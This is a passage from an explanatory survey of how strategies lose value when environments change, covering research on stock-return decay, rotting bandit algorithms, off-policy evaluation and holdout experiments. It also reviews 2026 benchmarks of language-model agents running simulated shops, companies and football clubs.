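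But the timing suggests a broader cause. For the ratios with the strongest returns in data from 1963 to 1980, returns did not fall on average between 1981 and 2004. After 2004, they were typically 20% to 50% of their original level. Chen and colleagues also ran a regression on the published predictors. Among those that the original studies did not explain as a reward for risk, returns were 42% lower after the original sample period. When the regression allowed for a general drop after 2004, this estimated decline fell to about zero, with a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points either way. They note that other researchers have linked the post-2004 drop to the rise of the internet and to investors learning from academic papers.

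McLean and Pontiff report that the decline they find after publication remains when they control for calendar time. Their result is not directly comparable with that of Chen and colleagues, whose regression separates out the years after the original data end, rather than the years after publication. In a December 2025 revision, Chen and colleagues say their results bear on investors' learning from academic research, among other subjects.

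The evidence on trading volume and correlations still suggests that some investors trade on published research, so publication may have caused some of the decline. But we can no longer infer from the size of the decline that publication caused most of it, or that a predictor would have kept its value if its discoverer had not published it.

*Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) lists other possible causes of a similar decline, including changes in volatility, trading costs, the reward for bearing risk and the mix of shares in the sample. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) shows how much the mix of shares can matter. Across all shares, the median published predictor earned about 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Among large companies' shares, it earned about 0.07% a month after 2005. The fall from 0.48% to 0.07% is 85%, but some of it comes from leaving out small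 companies.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, derive a half-life of about 18 months for trading signals, compared with five to seven years before investors widely used AI. Their formula for the half-life is ln 2/(θ + δ), where θ is a signal's natural rate of decay and δ is the extra decay caused by AI systems trading on similar signals. They set θ to 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months when δ is zero. They did not measure the 18-month figure; it follows from the values they assumed for how many institutions use AI and how similar the resulting signals are.

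It is plausible that similar AI systems wear out a signal faster by trading on it together, but the evidence section of Meng and Chen's paper does not test this. They simulated the hedge-fund returns they analyse, and calibrated the simulation to match a fall in half-lives from about 60 months to 18. They cite McLean and Pontiff for the earlier figure, but McLean and Pontiff's main regression estimates average returns in three periods rather than a half-life, and they write that they know of no theory of how long the decay should take. The 18-month figure is also not an observed result, so plans should not treat it as one.

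### Partners that are still learning

Agents that share a task can also spoil each other's strategies without competing. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies one "focal" agent in a game with fixed rules, alongside other agents (its peers) that keep learning. The peers' policies stay the same during an episode and change between episodes. For the focal agent, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is an average over what the peers might do:

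P_e(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π_e(b | s)

Here b is the peers' joint action, π_e is their policy in episode e, and P is the fixed rule of the game. When the peers learn, π_e changes, and so does P_e. The focal agent therefore faces a new problem after each of their updates, even if it stopped learning long ago.

Malenfant's main test environment is a corridor with two routes to a goal. The top route has a gate that opens only while the peer holds a switch. A rock blocks the bottom route until the peer clears it, and clearing the rock disables the top gate for the rest of the episode. A focal agent that has learned the top route succeeds only as long as the peer keeps holding the switch.

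Malenfant uses coverage to measure how much of a learned solution survives. Coverage is the share of successful episodes that contain a given pattern of steps, such as passing the top gate before reaching the goal. To attribute a change in coverage to the peers, an experimenter must keep the focal agent's policy the same in every measurement. It would also be useful to pair the unchanged focal agent with a saved copy of its earlier peers. If the earlier success returns, the peers' learning caused the failure.

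The size of the change in the peers' behaviour limits how far coverage can fall, so a pattern has a guaranteed minimum lifetime. Suppose an episode has at most 10 steps, half of all episodes succeed, and 95% of the successes contain the pattern. Suppose also that one update changes the probability of any set of peer actions by at most 0.0005 in any state. Over 10 steps, that can change the outcome of at most 5 episodes in 1,000. Of those 1,000 episodes, 500 succeed, and 475 of the successes contain the pattern. In the worst case, all five affected episodes still succeed but lose the pattern, which reduces coverage to 470 out of 500, or 94%. Each update can therefore lower coverage by at most one percentage point. If 85% is enough, the pattern remains usable for at least 10 updates.

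The general formula for the number of safe updates, rounded down, is

E* = m · p₀ / (c · η · (H − 1))

where m is the coverage the pattern can afford to lose (0.10 in the example), p₀ is the initial probability of success (0.5), and H − 1 is the largest number of steps (10). The peers' learning rate is η, and c is a constant such that no update changes their action probabilities by more than cη (0.0005). Halving the learning rate doubles the guarantee to 20 updates. If only one episode in ten succeeded at the start, the guarantee would shrink to 2 updates, because the same five episodes would be a larger share of the successes.

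The lifetime can be much longer than this minimum. A peer that stops learning, or whose policy goes back and forth, may preserve the pattern indefinitely. To get an upper limit as well, Malenfant assumes that the peer's updates keep eroding the pattern on average. That limit is also inversely proportional to the learning rate. The corridor results fit this closely:

| Peer's learning rate | Mean updates until coverage fell below the threshold (10 runs) | Learning rate × updates |
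|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 127.9 | 32.0 |
| 0.5 | 64.9 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 38.4 |

The last column would be constant if the relation were exact. Part of the rise at the highest rate comes from counting in whole updates. The corridor has only 12 states, so the close fit is stronger evidence for the derivation than for the claim that large teams of agents behave this way.

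High coverage doesn't guarantee that a strategy works. In another corridor experiment, the peer never cleared the rock but held the switch less and less reliably. Every success still went through the top gate, so coverage stayed at 100%. But the success rate of a fixed plan that gave up after a limited number of attempts at the gate fell from 100% to 10%. Anyone monitoring coverage therefore needs to monitor the success rate too.

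### Whether falling coverage predicts failure

Malenfant tested coverage as an early warning of failure in three further studies, each time against a simpler signal. Malenfant scored each signal by its average precision, which is 1 if the signal ranks every approaching failure above every false alarm.

Malenfant simulated a controller that had to keep a machine within bounds while the strength of the machine's actuator faded and recovered five times over 18,000 steps. Coverage was the share of acceptable positions from which the machine would still be within bounds one step later, even under the worst expected disturbance. Malenfant fixed the analysis before running 64 simulations. Low coverage predicted failure with an average precision of 0.592, against 0.355 for the trend in recent reward, and gave an average of 83 steps of warning, against 6 for the reward trend. Switching to a costlier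 backup controller when coverage fell produced a mean reward of 0.994, almost the same as when the monitor knew the actuator's true strength. Switching when recent reward fell produced 0.458, about the same as never switching. The comparison somewhat favours coverage, because coverage was calculated from known equations of the machine and the reward signal was not.

Another study trained a classifier of handwritten digits. In some phases, the position of a small bright patch indicated the correct digit in 98% of the images, and in others it was unrelated to the digit. Coverage was the share of correctly classified digits that the classifier would still get right whichever of ten positions the patch was in. Over 64 runs, again with the analysis fixed in advance, a drop in coverage predicted a fall in accuracy with an average precision of 0.384, compared with 0.345 for a measure of the association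 between patch and label. When low coverage triggered extra training on images with randomly placed patches, the mean reward was 0.950, compared with 0.938 when low accuracy was the trigger.

These two studies support coverage as a warning signal, but the actuator and the images changed on schedules that the learner could not affect, and neither study included peers.

Only the remaining study had a learning partner. In eight pairings in a foraging game, the partner twice learned to take the right-hand route and then returned to the left, while the focal agent kept its old left-hand policy. Malenfant had registered low current coverage as the predictor, but it did worse than the trend in reward, with an average precision of 0.526 against 0.743. Malenfant then reanalysed the same eight pairings using the drop in coverage over the previous three checkpoints, which scored 0.971 and beat the reward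 trend in every pairing. Drops measured over one to five checkpoints all scored above 0.90, so the result does not depend on the choice of three.

Malenfant chose the three-checkpoint drop for the foraging game after seeing the registered predictor fail there, and calls the result exploratory. The choice is less arbitrary than it might seem, because a three-checkpoint drop was the registered predictor in the digit study. The result still needs to be replicated on new pairings before anyone relies on the drop to predict that a partner's learning is about to make a strategy fail.

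## Separating the agent's own effect from outside change

Suppose a storage agent deletes 1 GB of old logs from an archive every day. After 50 days it finds nothing left. The agent may have emptied the archive itself, or an administrator may have just set up a cleaner that empties it every night. The agent's record of how much space it freed each day is the same in both cases, but the best plan would have been different.

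To see why, suppose the agent can also move 0.5 GB a day to a borrowed drive, which goes back to its owner after day 50, and that each day it can either use the drive or delete from the archive, but not both. If only the agent's deletions empty the archive, the best plan for 100 days is to use the drive first and then the archive, which frees 75 GB. Starting with the archive frees only 50 GB, because the drive is gone by the time the archive is empty. If the cleaner is going to empty the archive after day 50 whatever the agent does, the agent should start with the archive, which frees 50 GB. Starting with the drive would free only 25 GB.

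If an option is decaying because of outside change, the agent therefore has a reason to use it while it lasts, but if the agent's own use causes the decay, that can be a reason to save it.

### Bandit problems

The simplest setting for studying this choice is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round a learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives a reward that varies randomly around that option's average. The learner sees only the reward from the option it picked, so it has to divide its rounds between trying options to find out how good they are and using the one that looks best so far.

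In the basic bandit problem, each option's average reward never changes. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) lets the average decay. There, μ_i(t, n) is the expected reward of option i in round t after the learner has used it n times. This depends only on n for a rested option, and only on t for a restless one. An archive that only the agent empties is rested, and the borrowed drive is restless.

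The word "rotting" comes from *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017), which applied it to rewards that decay with use. Its examples are an advertisement that loses its effect on a person who keeps seeing it, and a worker who gets bored with a repetitive task. Seznec and colleagues use the word for decay from outside change as well as decay from use. They assume that expected rewards never rise, which rules out caches that refill.

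They measure a learner by its regret over T rounds, which is the expected total reward of the best possible plan minus the learner's own. The best plan is chosen with every μ_i(t, n) known in advance and may switch between options. This is a stricter standard than the best single option. In the example with the borrowed drive and the 50 GB archive, the best plan would free 75 GB and the best single option would free 50 GB.

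### One rule for either kind of decay

If all the options decay in the same way, someone who knew the expected rewards could simply choose the option with the highest one in each round. This is easy to see for restless options, because the choice doesn't affect any option's later rewards.

If options are rested, meaning their rewards change only when the agent uses them, and those rewards only fall, the agent does best by always taking the highest reward available. Suppose option A gives rewards of 10, then 6, then 3 on successive uses, and option B gives 8, then 7, then 1. The agent then collects 10, 8, 7 and 6 in four rounds. These are the four highest numbers on the two lists, so no other order can do better. This works because the agent never has to take a lower reward to reach a higher one.

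A learner that knows all its options decay in one way therefore doesn't need to know which way. It only needs to work out which option is best now. The difficulty is that recent rewards are few and noisy, while older rewards may be out of date. Seznec and colleagues' algorithm, RAW-UCB (for "rotting adaptive window upper confidence bound"), deals with this in four steps:

1. Use each option once.
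2. For each option, average its last h rewards, for every h from 1 up to the number of times the learner has used it. Add a margin of √(2σ²α ln t / h) to each average, where σ measures the noise, t is the round and α sets how cautious the algorithm is.
3. Give each option a score equal to the smallest of these sums.
4. Use the option with the highest score, record its reward and return to step 2.

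Since expected rewards never rise, an option's average expected reward over its last h uses is at least as high as its expected reward on the next use. Each sum in step 2 is therefore very likely to be an upper limit on that next expected reward, and the smallest sum is the tightest limit.

For example, suppose the margin is 4/√h, where h is the number of recent rewards averaged. Option A gave a reward of 10 on each of its first 12 uses and 4 on each of its last 4. Averaging all 16 rewards gives 8.5, and adding the margin of 1 gives a limit of 9.5. The limit is 4 + 4 = 8 for the latest reward alone and 4 + 2 = 6 for the last four. No other window gives a lower limit, so A scores 6. Option B gave a reward of 7 on all of its 16 uses and scores 7 + 1 = 8. RAW-UCB picks B, whereas a learner that always averaged the whole history would have picked A.

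Because RAW-UCB assumes that rewards never rise, it also doesn't have to deliberately recheck options it has abandoned. When rewards can rise, a learner has to keep checking such options in case they have improved.

Seznec and colleagues prove that when all the options are rested, RAW-UCB's regret grows roughly in proportion to √(KT). With a hundred times as many rounds, regret is about ten times as large, so the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. No algorithm can guarantee a slower rate than √(KT), even when rewards never change. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues had already shown in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2019) that an earlier algorithm nearly achieves this rate for rested options. When all the options are restless and the total amount of decay is fixed, RAW-UCB's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is also the best possible rate. In both cases,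 "roughly" leaves out factors that grow only logarithmically with T. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which kind of decay it faces, how large the decay is or how many rounds there will be.

Seznec and colleagues also tested RAW-UCB on click rates for news articles on Yahoo's front page, estimated from ten days of records in May 2009. They used the hours from 6 pm to 6 am, when people in the US read less and less news. After tuning, RAW-UCB consistently had lower regret than Exp3.S, an algorithm for rewards that can change in any way, and did about as well as one that looks for sudden changes. The click rates in this test depended only on the time, not on how often the learner showed an article, so the test is evidence about outside decay. They used simulations to study decay from use.

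### When both kinds of decay occur together

If one option is rested and another is restless, taking the highest current reward can be a mistake, as it was with the archive and the borrowed drive. Seznec and colleagues prove that for any learner, there is a problem with one option of each kind, and rewards between 0 and 1, in which the learner's regret is at least T/8 (rounded down).

The archive and the drive illustrate their proof. The agent has 100 days. The drive takes 0.5 GB a day until day 50, and only the agent's deletions reduce the archive. But now the agent doesn't know whether the archive holds 50 GB or more than it could delete in 100 days.

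During the first 50 days, the archive yields 1 GB each day the agent uses it, whatever its size. The agent therefore cannot distinguish the two cases during this period, and it will use the drive on the same number of days, n, in both. If the archive is large, each day on the drive wastes half a gigabyte, so the agent loses at least n/2 GB. If the archive holds 50 GB, each early day on the archive wastes a day of the drive, so the agent loses at least (50 − n)/2 GB.

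| Days on the drive, out of the first 50 | Smallest possible loss, large archive | Smallest possible loss, 50 GB archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 GB | 25 GB |
| 25 | 12.5 GB | 12.5 GB |
| 50 | 25 GB | 0 GB |

Whatever n is, one of the two losses is at least 12.5 GB, which is T/8 with T = 100 days. A learner that chooses at random does no better, because the same argument applies to its average n.

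Knowing the cause of the decay wouldn't have helped here, because the agent still wouldn't know the size of the archive. The proof would hold even if the agent knew that only its own deletions reduce the archive and knew the date the drive will be gone. A command that lists the archive's files would solve the problem on the first day, but the reward signal alone cannot.

The theorem rules out a learner whose average loss per round is guaranteed to shrink towards zero for every mixture. This is a worst-case result, so the loss under an ordinary mixture of decay need not be T/8. The proof uses an option that yields its full amount until it suddenly yields nothing, whereas a gradual fall in the archive's yield would give the agent some warning. Past experience also helps. If only one archive in ten is small, an agent that always starts with the archive loses an average of 2.5 GB, because it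 loses 25 GB a tenth of the time. Even without such knowledge, an agent that splits the first 50 days equally can free 87.5 GB out of a possible 100, or 62.5 GB out of a possible 75.

Some combinations are still manageable. Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering*, study options that can age one another. Two options are linked if using either one ages the other. If there are no links, every option is rested, and if all the options are linked to each other, they all age in every round and so are restless. When the options form separate groups, with each option linked to every other member of its group and to none outside it, choosing the option with the highest current reward is still the best plan, and RAW-UCB's average loss per round still shrinks.

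For every other pattern of links, there is a problem in which any learner's regret is at least T/12. Suppose a radio station's listeners get tired of singers they have heard too often. Playing a duet makes them tired of both singers' solo songs, but playing one singer's solo song doesn't make them tired of the other's. The station can't tell early on whether the duet will stay popular, in which case it should keep playing it, or whether playing it is making listeners tired of two solo songs that it could have played one after the other. Genalti and colleagues' links always work in both directions, so they can't represent the walking-or-running robot, because running wears out the motors it uses for walking but walking does no damage.

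### Predicting a new strategy from records of an old one

A bandit learner finds out what an option does by trying it, but someone deciding whether to adopt a new strategy may have only the records of an old one, which was changing the environment while it was in use. Chandak and colleagues designed their method, OPEN, for this situation.

Suppose a shop has offered a discount on a random 20% of days and wants to know what would happen if it offered one on 80%. At first, a discount raises that day's sales from 1,000 to 1,200. But some customers learn to wait for the next discount, so each discount lowers all later sales by 1%.

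OPEN begins with importance sampling, which reweights the old records so that they represent the new strategy. The weight of a record is the probability of the recorded action under the new strategy divided by its probability under the old one. Each discount day gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each ordinary day gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Before any customers have learned to wait, the weighted average is

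0.2 × 4 × 1,200 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 1,160

which is what the shop would earn per day at first with discounts on 80% of days. The method works only if the old strategy sometimes took every action that the new one might take. It also becomes very noisy when each record contains many decisions, because their weights multiply. Ten decisions with a weight of 4 each give a combined weight of more than a million, so a single record can dominate the estimate.

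The reweighted records show what the new strategy would have earned on each past day, but only with customers whose habits the old strategy had shaped. Those customers saw discounts on only 20% of days, so their spending fell by an average of 0.2% a day. With discounts on 80% of days, it would fall by an average of 0.8% a day.

OPEN corrects for this by also estimating how the environment would have changed from one day to the next if the new strategy had been in use. It weights each day-to-day change according to the action that came before it. Changes that follow a discount get a weight of 4 and changes that follow an ordinary day get 0.25, so the average fall is 0.2 × 4 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0% = 0.8%.

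This second weighting separates the shop's own effect from outside change. If a recession were causing the whole decline, sales would fall as much after ordinary days as after discount days, and the reweighting would not change the average fall. If the shop planned to keep its old strategy, every weight would be 1 and it would not need to separate the causes.

OPEN then fits a rule that predicts each day's performance from the previous day's. For the shop, the right rule is to multiply by 0.992. But the daily estimates are noisy, and noise in a regression's input pulls the fitted multiplier towards zero, however much data there is. If the squared noise adds up to as much as the squared true values, ordinary regression gives a multiplier of 0.496, which predicts that sales will roughly halve by the next day.

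The remedy is an instrumental variable, a quantity related to the true input but not to its noise. Chandak and colleagues use an earlier day's estimate as the instrument. They predict each day's estimate from it, which removes much of the noise, and then use the predicted values as the input to the regression. They prove that the fitted multiplier approaches the right value as the records grow, if both relationships are linear. OPEN then predicts the next day, uses that prediction to predict the day after, and so on.

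All this depends on Chandak and colleagues' assumption that the way performance changes is fixed. Predicting the next value sometimes takes more than one past value. In a regular cycle, for example, one value doesn't show whether performance is rising or falling, but two can. The assumption fails for a motor that breaks without warning. It also fails for the 50 GB archive, which yields 1 GB a day until it is empty, so past yields don't show when it will run out.

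### How well OPEN predicted

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulations. In two of them, their walking-or-running robot and a car whose engine loses more power the faster the car drives, only the agent's actions caused the change. In the third, a simulation of diabetes treatment, the patient's body alternated between two conditions regardless of treatment. In the fourth, four air ambulances served 34 zones. The rate of urgent calls rose and fell for outside reasons, and each ambulance became slower the more often it flew.

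Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials of OPEN for each speed of change. In each trial, OPEN used records of 2,000 episodes under one strategy to predict how another would perform over the next 200. They show the errors only in graphs, without printed values. When the environment was changing, OPEN's predictions were generally less biased than those of both a method that ignores change and Pro-WLS, which projects past trends forward as if their causes were external. When change was fast, OPEN's predictions sometimes varied so much between trials that its mean squared error was high.

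OPEN also did better than Pro-WLS in the diabetes simulation, where the agent had no effect on the change and the second weighting had nothing to correct. Chandak and colleagues attribute the difference to Pro-WLS's sensitivity to its settings. Some of OPEN's advantage in the other simulations may therefore come from better forecasting, and the comparison doesn't show how much the second weighting contributed. OPEN gives a single predicted value with no margin of error, and Chandak and colleagues warn that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible.

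When change comes only from outside and follows a calendar, a simpler approach may work better. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) predicts a strategy's value at a future date mainly from records that share a feature with that date, such as the day of the week or the season. A shop could estimate next December's sales from last December's. The method treats rewards as depending on the date, the situation and the current action, but not on past actions. If a year of discounts had changed the customers, the method could not attribute that change to the discounts.

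### Withholding the strategy at random

The most direct way to measure an agent's own effect is to withhold its strategy from a random part of the environment. Suppose an agent clears the caches on 200 machines and frees an average of 30 GB from each. Once the caches refill, it clears them every day on 100 randomly chosen machines and leaves the other 100 alone. A month later, the developers run the same code once on every machine. It frees an average of 1 GB on the machines the agent has been clearing and 24 GB on the others.

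Outside changes, such as users switching to programs that store less, affect both groups. They account for the drop from 30 GB to 24 GB, and the agent's own clearing accounts for the other 23 GB. The random choice matters because developers who picked the machines themselves might have spared the ones that people used least. The final run also empties the caches on the spared machines, so they can no longer serve as a comparison. If the developers want to repeat the measurement later, they should run the code on only some of the spared machines.

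Large websites use the same idea. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how platforms such as Facebook, which run thousands of experiments a day, keep a "holdout" group of users who see none of the changes, to measure the cumulative effect over a long period. Facebook's advertising holdout began in 2013 and covers a random 0.5% of users.

Such experiments may need to run for a long time, because people adapt slowly. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) studied how Google's users become more or less inclined to interact with ads on its search page. According to the review *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), Google found that such learned effects were still growing after many weeks, and the music service Pandora found that the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months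 and a year.

Effects can also fade. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users per group. After an update, one group saw a special page about new features. That group's page views were 3.11% lower than the other group's in the first week, but there was no significant difference by the end of the third week.

A longer experiment doesn't help if the strategy's effects spill over from one group to the other. Suppose officials close a random half of a lake to fishing to test whether a fleet is causing a decline in fish. If the fish swim freely between the halves, both will end up with the same number of fish. Fishing would then appear to have no effect, even if the fleet caused the whole decline.

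Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If an agent frees 5 GB on each machine it manages by moving files onto a separate spared machine, each spared machine loses 5 GB of free space. The comparison then shows a benefit of 10 GB per machine, although the network as a whole has gained no space.

The usual remedy is to randomise larger units that have less effect on one another, such as whole lakes or whole networks. The pseudonymous writer Gwern did this when testing whether banner advertisements reduced traffic to a personal website. A reader who dislikes the advertisements may share fewer pages, which reduces visits from other people. An experiment that randomised individual page views would miss this loss, so Gwern randomised by day for nine months and found that the advertisements reduced total traffic substantially. Days can still affect one another, since an article that someone shares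 on Monday can bring in readers on Tuesday.

Using larger units also leaves fewer to compare. With four networks, there are only six ways to choose the two where the strategy is withheld, so even if the agent had no effect, those two would be the best two one time in six. If there is only one network, the developers can switch the strategy on and off in random periods, but this works only if its effects fade quickly once it stops. For example, an archive that the agent emptied in the first period will still be empty in the second.

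## Testing a strategy under later conditions

Withholding a strategy at random measures the effects it has already had on its environment. Before deployment, developers need to estimate how well the strategy will work later, usually from past records alone. The most common test holds out a random part of those records, but it is the weakest test for this purpose because it gives no information about later dates.

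### Random splits, date splits and rolling evaluation

Suppose a company receives 1,200 spam messages a month. Half contain phrases that spammers have used for years, and the rest contain newer ones. Spammers introduce one new phrase each month, use it for three months and then drop it, so each of the three newest phrases appears in 200 messages a month. A filter catches a message if the filter's training data included that message's phrase.

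The company collects a year of messages, trains a filter on a random 80% and tests it on the other 20%. The training set contains examples of every phrase, so the filter catches all the spam in the test set. Its later results are worse:

| Test | Share of spam caught |
|---|---|
| Random split | 100% |
| First month after the training data end | 83% |
| Second month | 67% |
| Third month and later | 50% |

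The random split overstated the filter's future accuracy because the filter could learn March's new phrase from other messages sent in March. When the filter is used on future messages, it won't have been trained on others from the same period.

Splitting by date removes this advantage, but the gap between training and testing should match the gap between training and actual use. If the company trains on January to November and tests on December, it gets 83%, which is the right figure for a filter in its first month of use. If it plans to update the filter only every three months, it should also train on January to September and test on December, which gives 50%.

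A single test month may be unusual, so rolling evaluation uses several. The company trains on January to June and tests on July, then trains on January to July and tests on August, and so on through December. The six results show the worst month as well as the average, and whether accuracy falls steadily or suddenly. They aren't independent, because the training sets overlap, and six months is too short to learn much about events that happen once a decade.

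Both methods can leak information from the future. If a message arrived in November but nobody reported it as spam until January, a filter trained at the end of November could not have used that report. Language models add a further risk because their training text may describe events in the test period.

A date split can capture reactions to a strategy if the records include them. McLean and Pontiff compared stock-market predictors before and after publication, so their later data included any response from investors. No such records exist for a strategy that nobody has used yet, so a date split can't capture reactions to it.

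### Why replaying a log cannot reveal a reaction

Developers often test a new strategy by replaying a log, which means running it on recorded situations and scoring what it would have done. Suppose the company considers a new filter with an added rule that blocks links to a certain web host. The old filter ignored this host, which appears in 40% of last year's spam. The new filter catches 90% of the recorded spam, but would catch only 50% without the added rule.

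If spammers never change hosts, the filter will keep catching 90% of spam. If they leave any host within a week of a filter blocking it, the filter will soon catch 50%. Last year's log would be the same in both cases, because the old filter never blocked the host. The company therefore can't tell from the log which case it is in, however it splits the data.

If the old filter had sometimes blocked the host at random, methods such as OPEN could reweight the records. However, spammers may respond differently to an occasional random block than to a permanent one.

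Replaying recorded conditions is a fair test when the agent is too small to affect its environment. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *FM-Bench* that StockBench, which tests language models as share traders, replays real markets that the models' trades never move. That is reasonable for someone buying a few hundred shares, but not for a fund whose orders make up much of a day's trading.

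### Simulating the response

A simulation can include a rule for how the world responds. The company could simulate spammers who leave a blocked host after a week, and would see the new filter's catch rate fall from 90% to 50%. But the one-week delay is an assumption, and the simulation will never produce a response that its makers left out. Trying several assumptions is more informative, because it shows whether the best strategy depends on them.

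Developers have recently built many simulations to test language-model agents. In some, the environment changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In others, the effects of the agent's decisions accumulate, but this does not always mean that anyone reacts to its strategy. For example, a simulated shop may sell out of a product because of the agent's earlier decision, without anyone reacting to its strategy. Rivals do react to it if they copy the agent's best products, as do suppliers if they raise prices because the agent always pays.

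### Agents whose tools change

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns existing tests into chains of versions. In one chain, the agent must always publish a web page on port 8080, but the versions differ in the deployment method, the page's location, the file permissions or the rules about code branches. Other chains follow changes in software projects or in a user's preferences. The command-line part has 441 tasks, in chains of four or five versions. Each version stays fixed while the agent works on it, and the next one is the same whatever the agent did, so the environment does not react to the agent's strategy.

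Agents averaged 39.6% accuracy across the three kinds of chain. An agent that couldn't do the original task would probably fail the later versions too, so this average doesn't by itself show poor adaptation. The drop in each agent's accuracy from the first version to later ones would be a better measure.

Xu and colleagues also report chain accuracy, which counts a chain as solved only if the agent solves every version. This measure can be low without any failure to adapt. An agent with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would complete about 33% of five-version chains.

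Agents may fail because many of them store only the latest state of their environment, so they lose old rules that still apply to an older release. Xu and colleagues gave agents a history of each change to their memory and the reason for it. This improved average accuracy by 1.5% and chain accuracy by 3.7%. It also improved results on two standard tests, GAIA and LoCoMo, by 6.1% and 4.8%, so the benefit may come from better memory in general.

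Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, made a before-and-after comparison using tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. They checked remote tool servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. They identified 11 kinds of change from the servers' version histories, such as adding a tool or altering a tool's inputs, and had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers.

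Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with different versions of the tools. Task performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools reduced performance the most, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

The changes did not depend on what the agents did. The agents also received a description of the current tools at the start of each task, so they did not have to discover that anything had changed. Some of the drop may therefore be because the new toolsets are harder to use, even for an agent that never saw the old ones.

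### Agents whose own decisions accumulate

In *EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), agents run three simulated businesses for up to a year. One is an online platform that loses users unless the agent acts. Raising engagement keeps users but lowers content quality, while stricter moderation improves quality but discourages creators. The agent has to discover these rules, which stay fixed. EcoGym records the consequences of the agent's decisions, but nobody in it adapts to the agent's strategy.

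A low score can therefore mean that the agent did not work out the rules. Success in one business was also a poor guide to success in another. Of the 11 models, GPT-5 Mini earned the most as a freelancer, at 2,991, but had the lowest net worth in the vending business, at 475. The freelance result comes from a single run. The scores date from February 2026, so the models are old. In September, GPT-6 Astra led a related simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, with an average balance of $15,515 over five runs. Scores from the two simulations are not comparable.

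*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had agents run an online shop for a simulated year, choosing from 98,843 real products. The simulation came close to replaying a log, because it took each product's recorded daily demand from June 2025 to May 2026 and adjusted it for the shop's price, its rating and how long it had listed the product. Refunds and late deliveries lower the rating, which reduces later demand. But no rival copies a successful product or undercuts its price, as real sellers probably would.

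Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes did best of the 16 combinations of model and agent software. It ended with an average of 59,460 yuan, 27.3% of the 217,610 yuan averaged by three people who had never run an online shop. A shop run by simple rules ended with 24,480 yuan, which was more than six of the 16 combinations did.

Some of the agents' failures had little to do with changing demand. One agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of its remaining 523 turns. Another mistook day 285 for the end of the year and stopped filling empty product slots.

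Shi and colleagues isolate adaptation by comparing the products an agent listed each month with the same yearly mix spread evenly over the months. Suppose electric fans sell better than 90% of products for half the year and better than 30% for the other half, and hot-water bags do the reverse. An agent that always lists whichever is selling better scores 90 every month. The same products in a constant mix would score 60, so the agent's gain from timing is 30. An agent that lists both all year gains nothing from timing. Across the 48 runs, those with larger gains tended to end with higher assets. This measure is better evidence about adaptation than the final balance, which also depends on pricing and persistence.

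*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company that starts with $1 million and runs for 500 days. Customers' preferences and the economy change regardless of what the agent does, but a competitor reacts to the agent. The competitor raises customers' expectations on a fixed schedule, and also by 20% to 50% of the agent's total quality improvement. It catches up more slowly when the agent improves the product for particular groups of customers.

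Sixteen models had three runs each. Only three finished their best run above $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A rule-based strategy that kept prices fixed and adjusted computing capacity to recent use made $15.8 million. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu chose this strategy by searching over many settings in the simulator, an advantage the models did not have. Even so, its result shows that a company could outperform every model with very little adaptation.

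The models that attempted a 50-day version also all finished below their starting cash. A shorter run leaves less time to earn back early spending, but also less change to adapt to. However, removing the competitor made the full task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Low scores on *CEO-BENCH* therefore seem to reflect general difficulty in running the company, which the competitor makes worse, and are weak evidence of poor adaptation.

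A single total can also hide specific weaknesses. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which uses a fixed model of demand and rule-based suppliers, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. *FromPitch2Board* (2026) varies how much of a football club the agent controls, and for how long, within the same simulated world, which is one way to find the source of a weakness.

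*FM-Bench* also uses football management and tests the same models with and without rivals that can adapt. Each agent runs a club for 20 simulated years. In the solo version, its 15 rivals are scripts that never learn, although the player market reacts to the agent by a fixed rule that raises a club's hidden asking price when the club rejects the agent's bid. In the shared version, 15 language models and one script compete in the same league.

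| Model | Solo score, mean of three runs (rank) | Shared-league score, one run (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.9 (1) | 76.3 (1) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.5 (2) | 39.7 (9) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7 (3) | 38.4 (10) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.2 (5) | 62.5 (2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2 (9) | 52.1 (3) |

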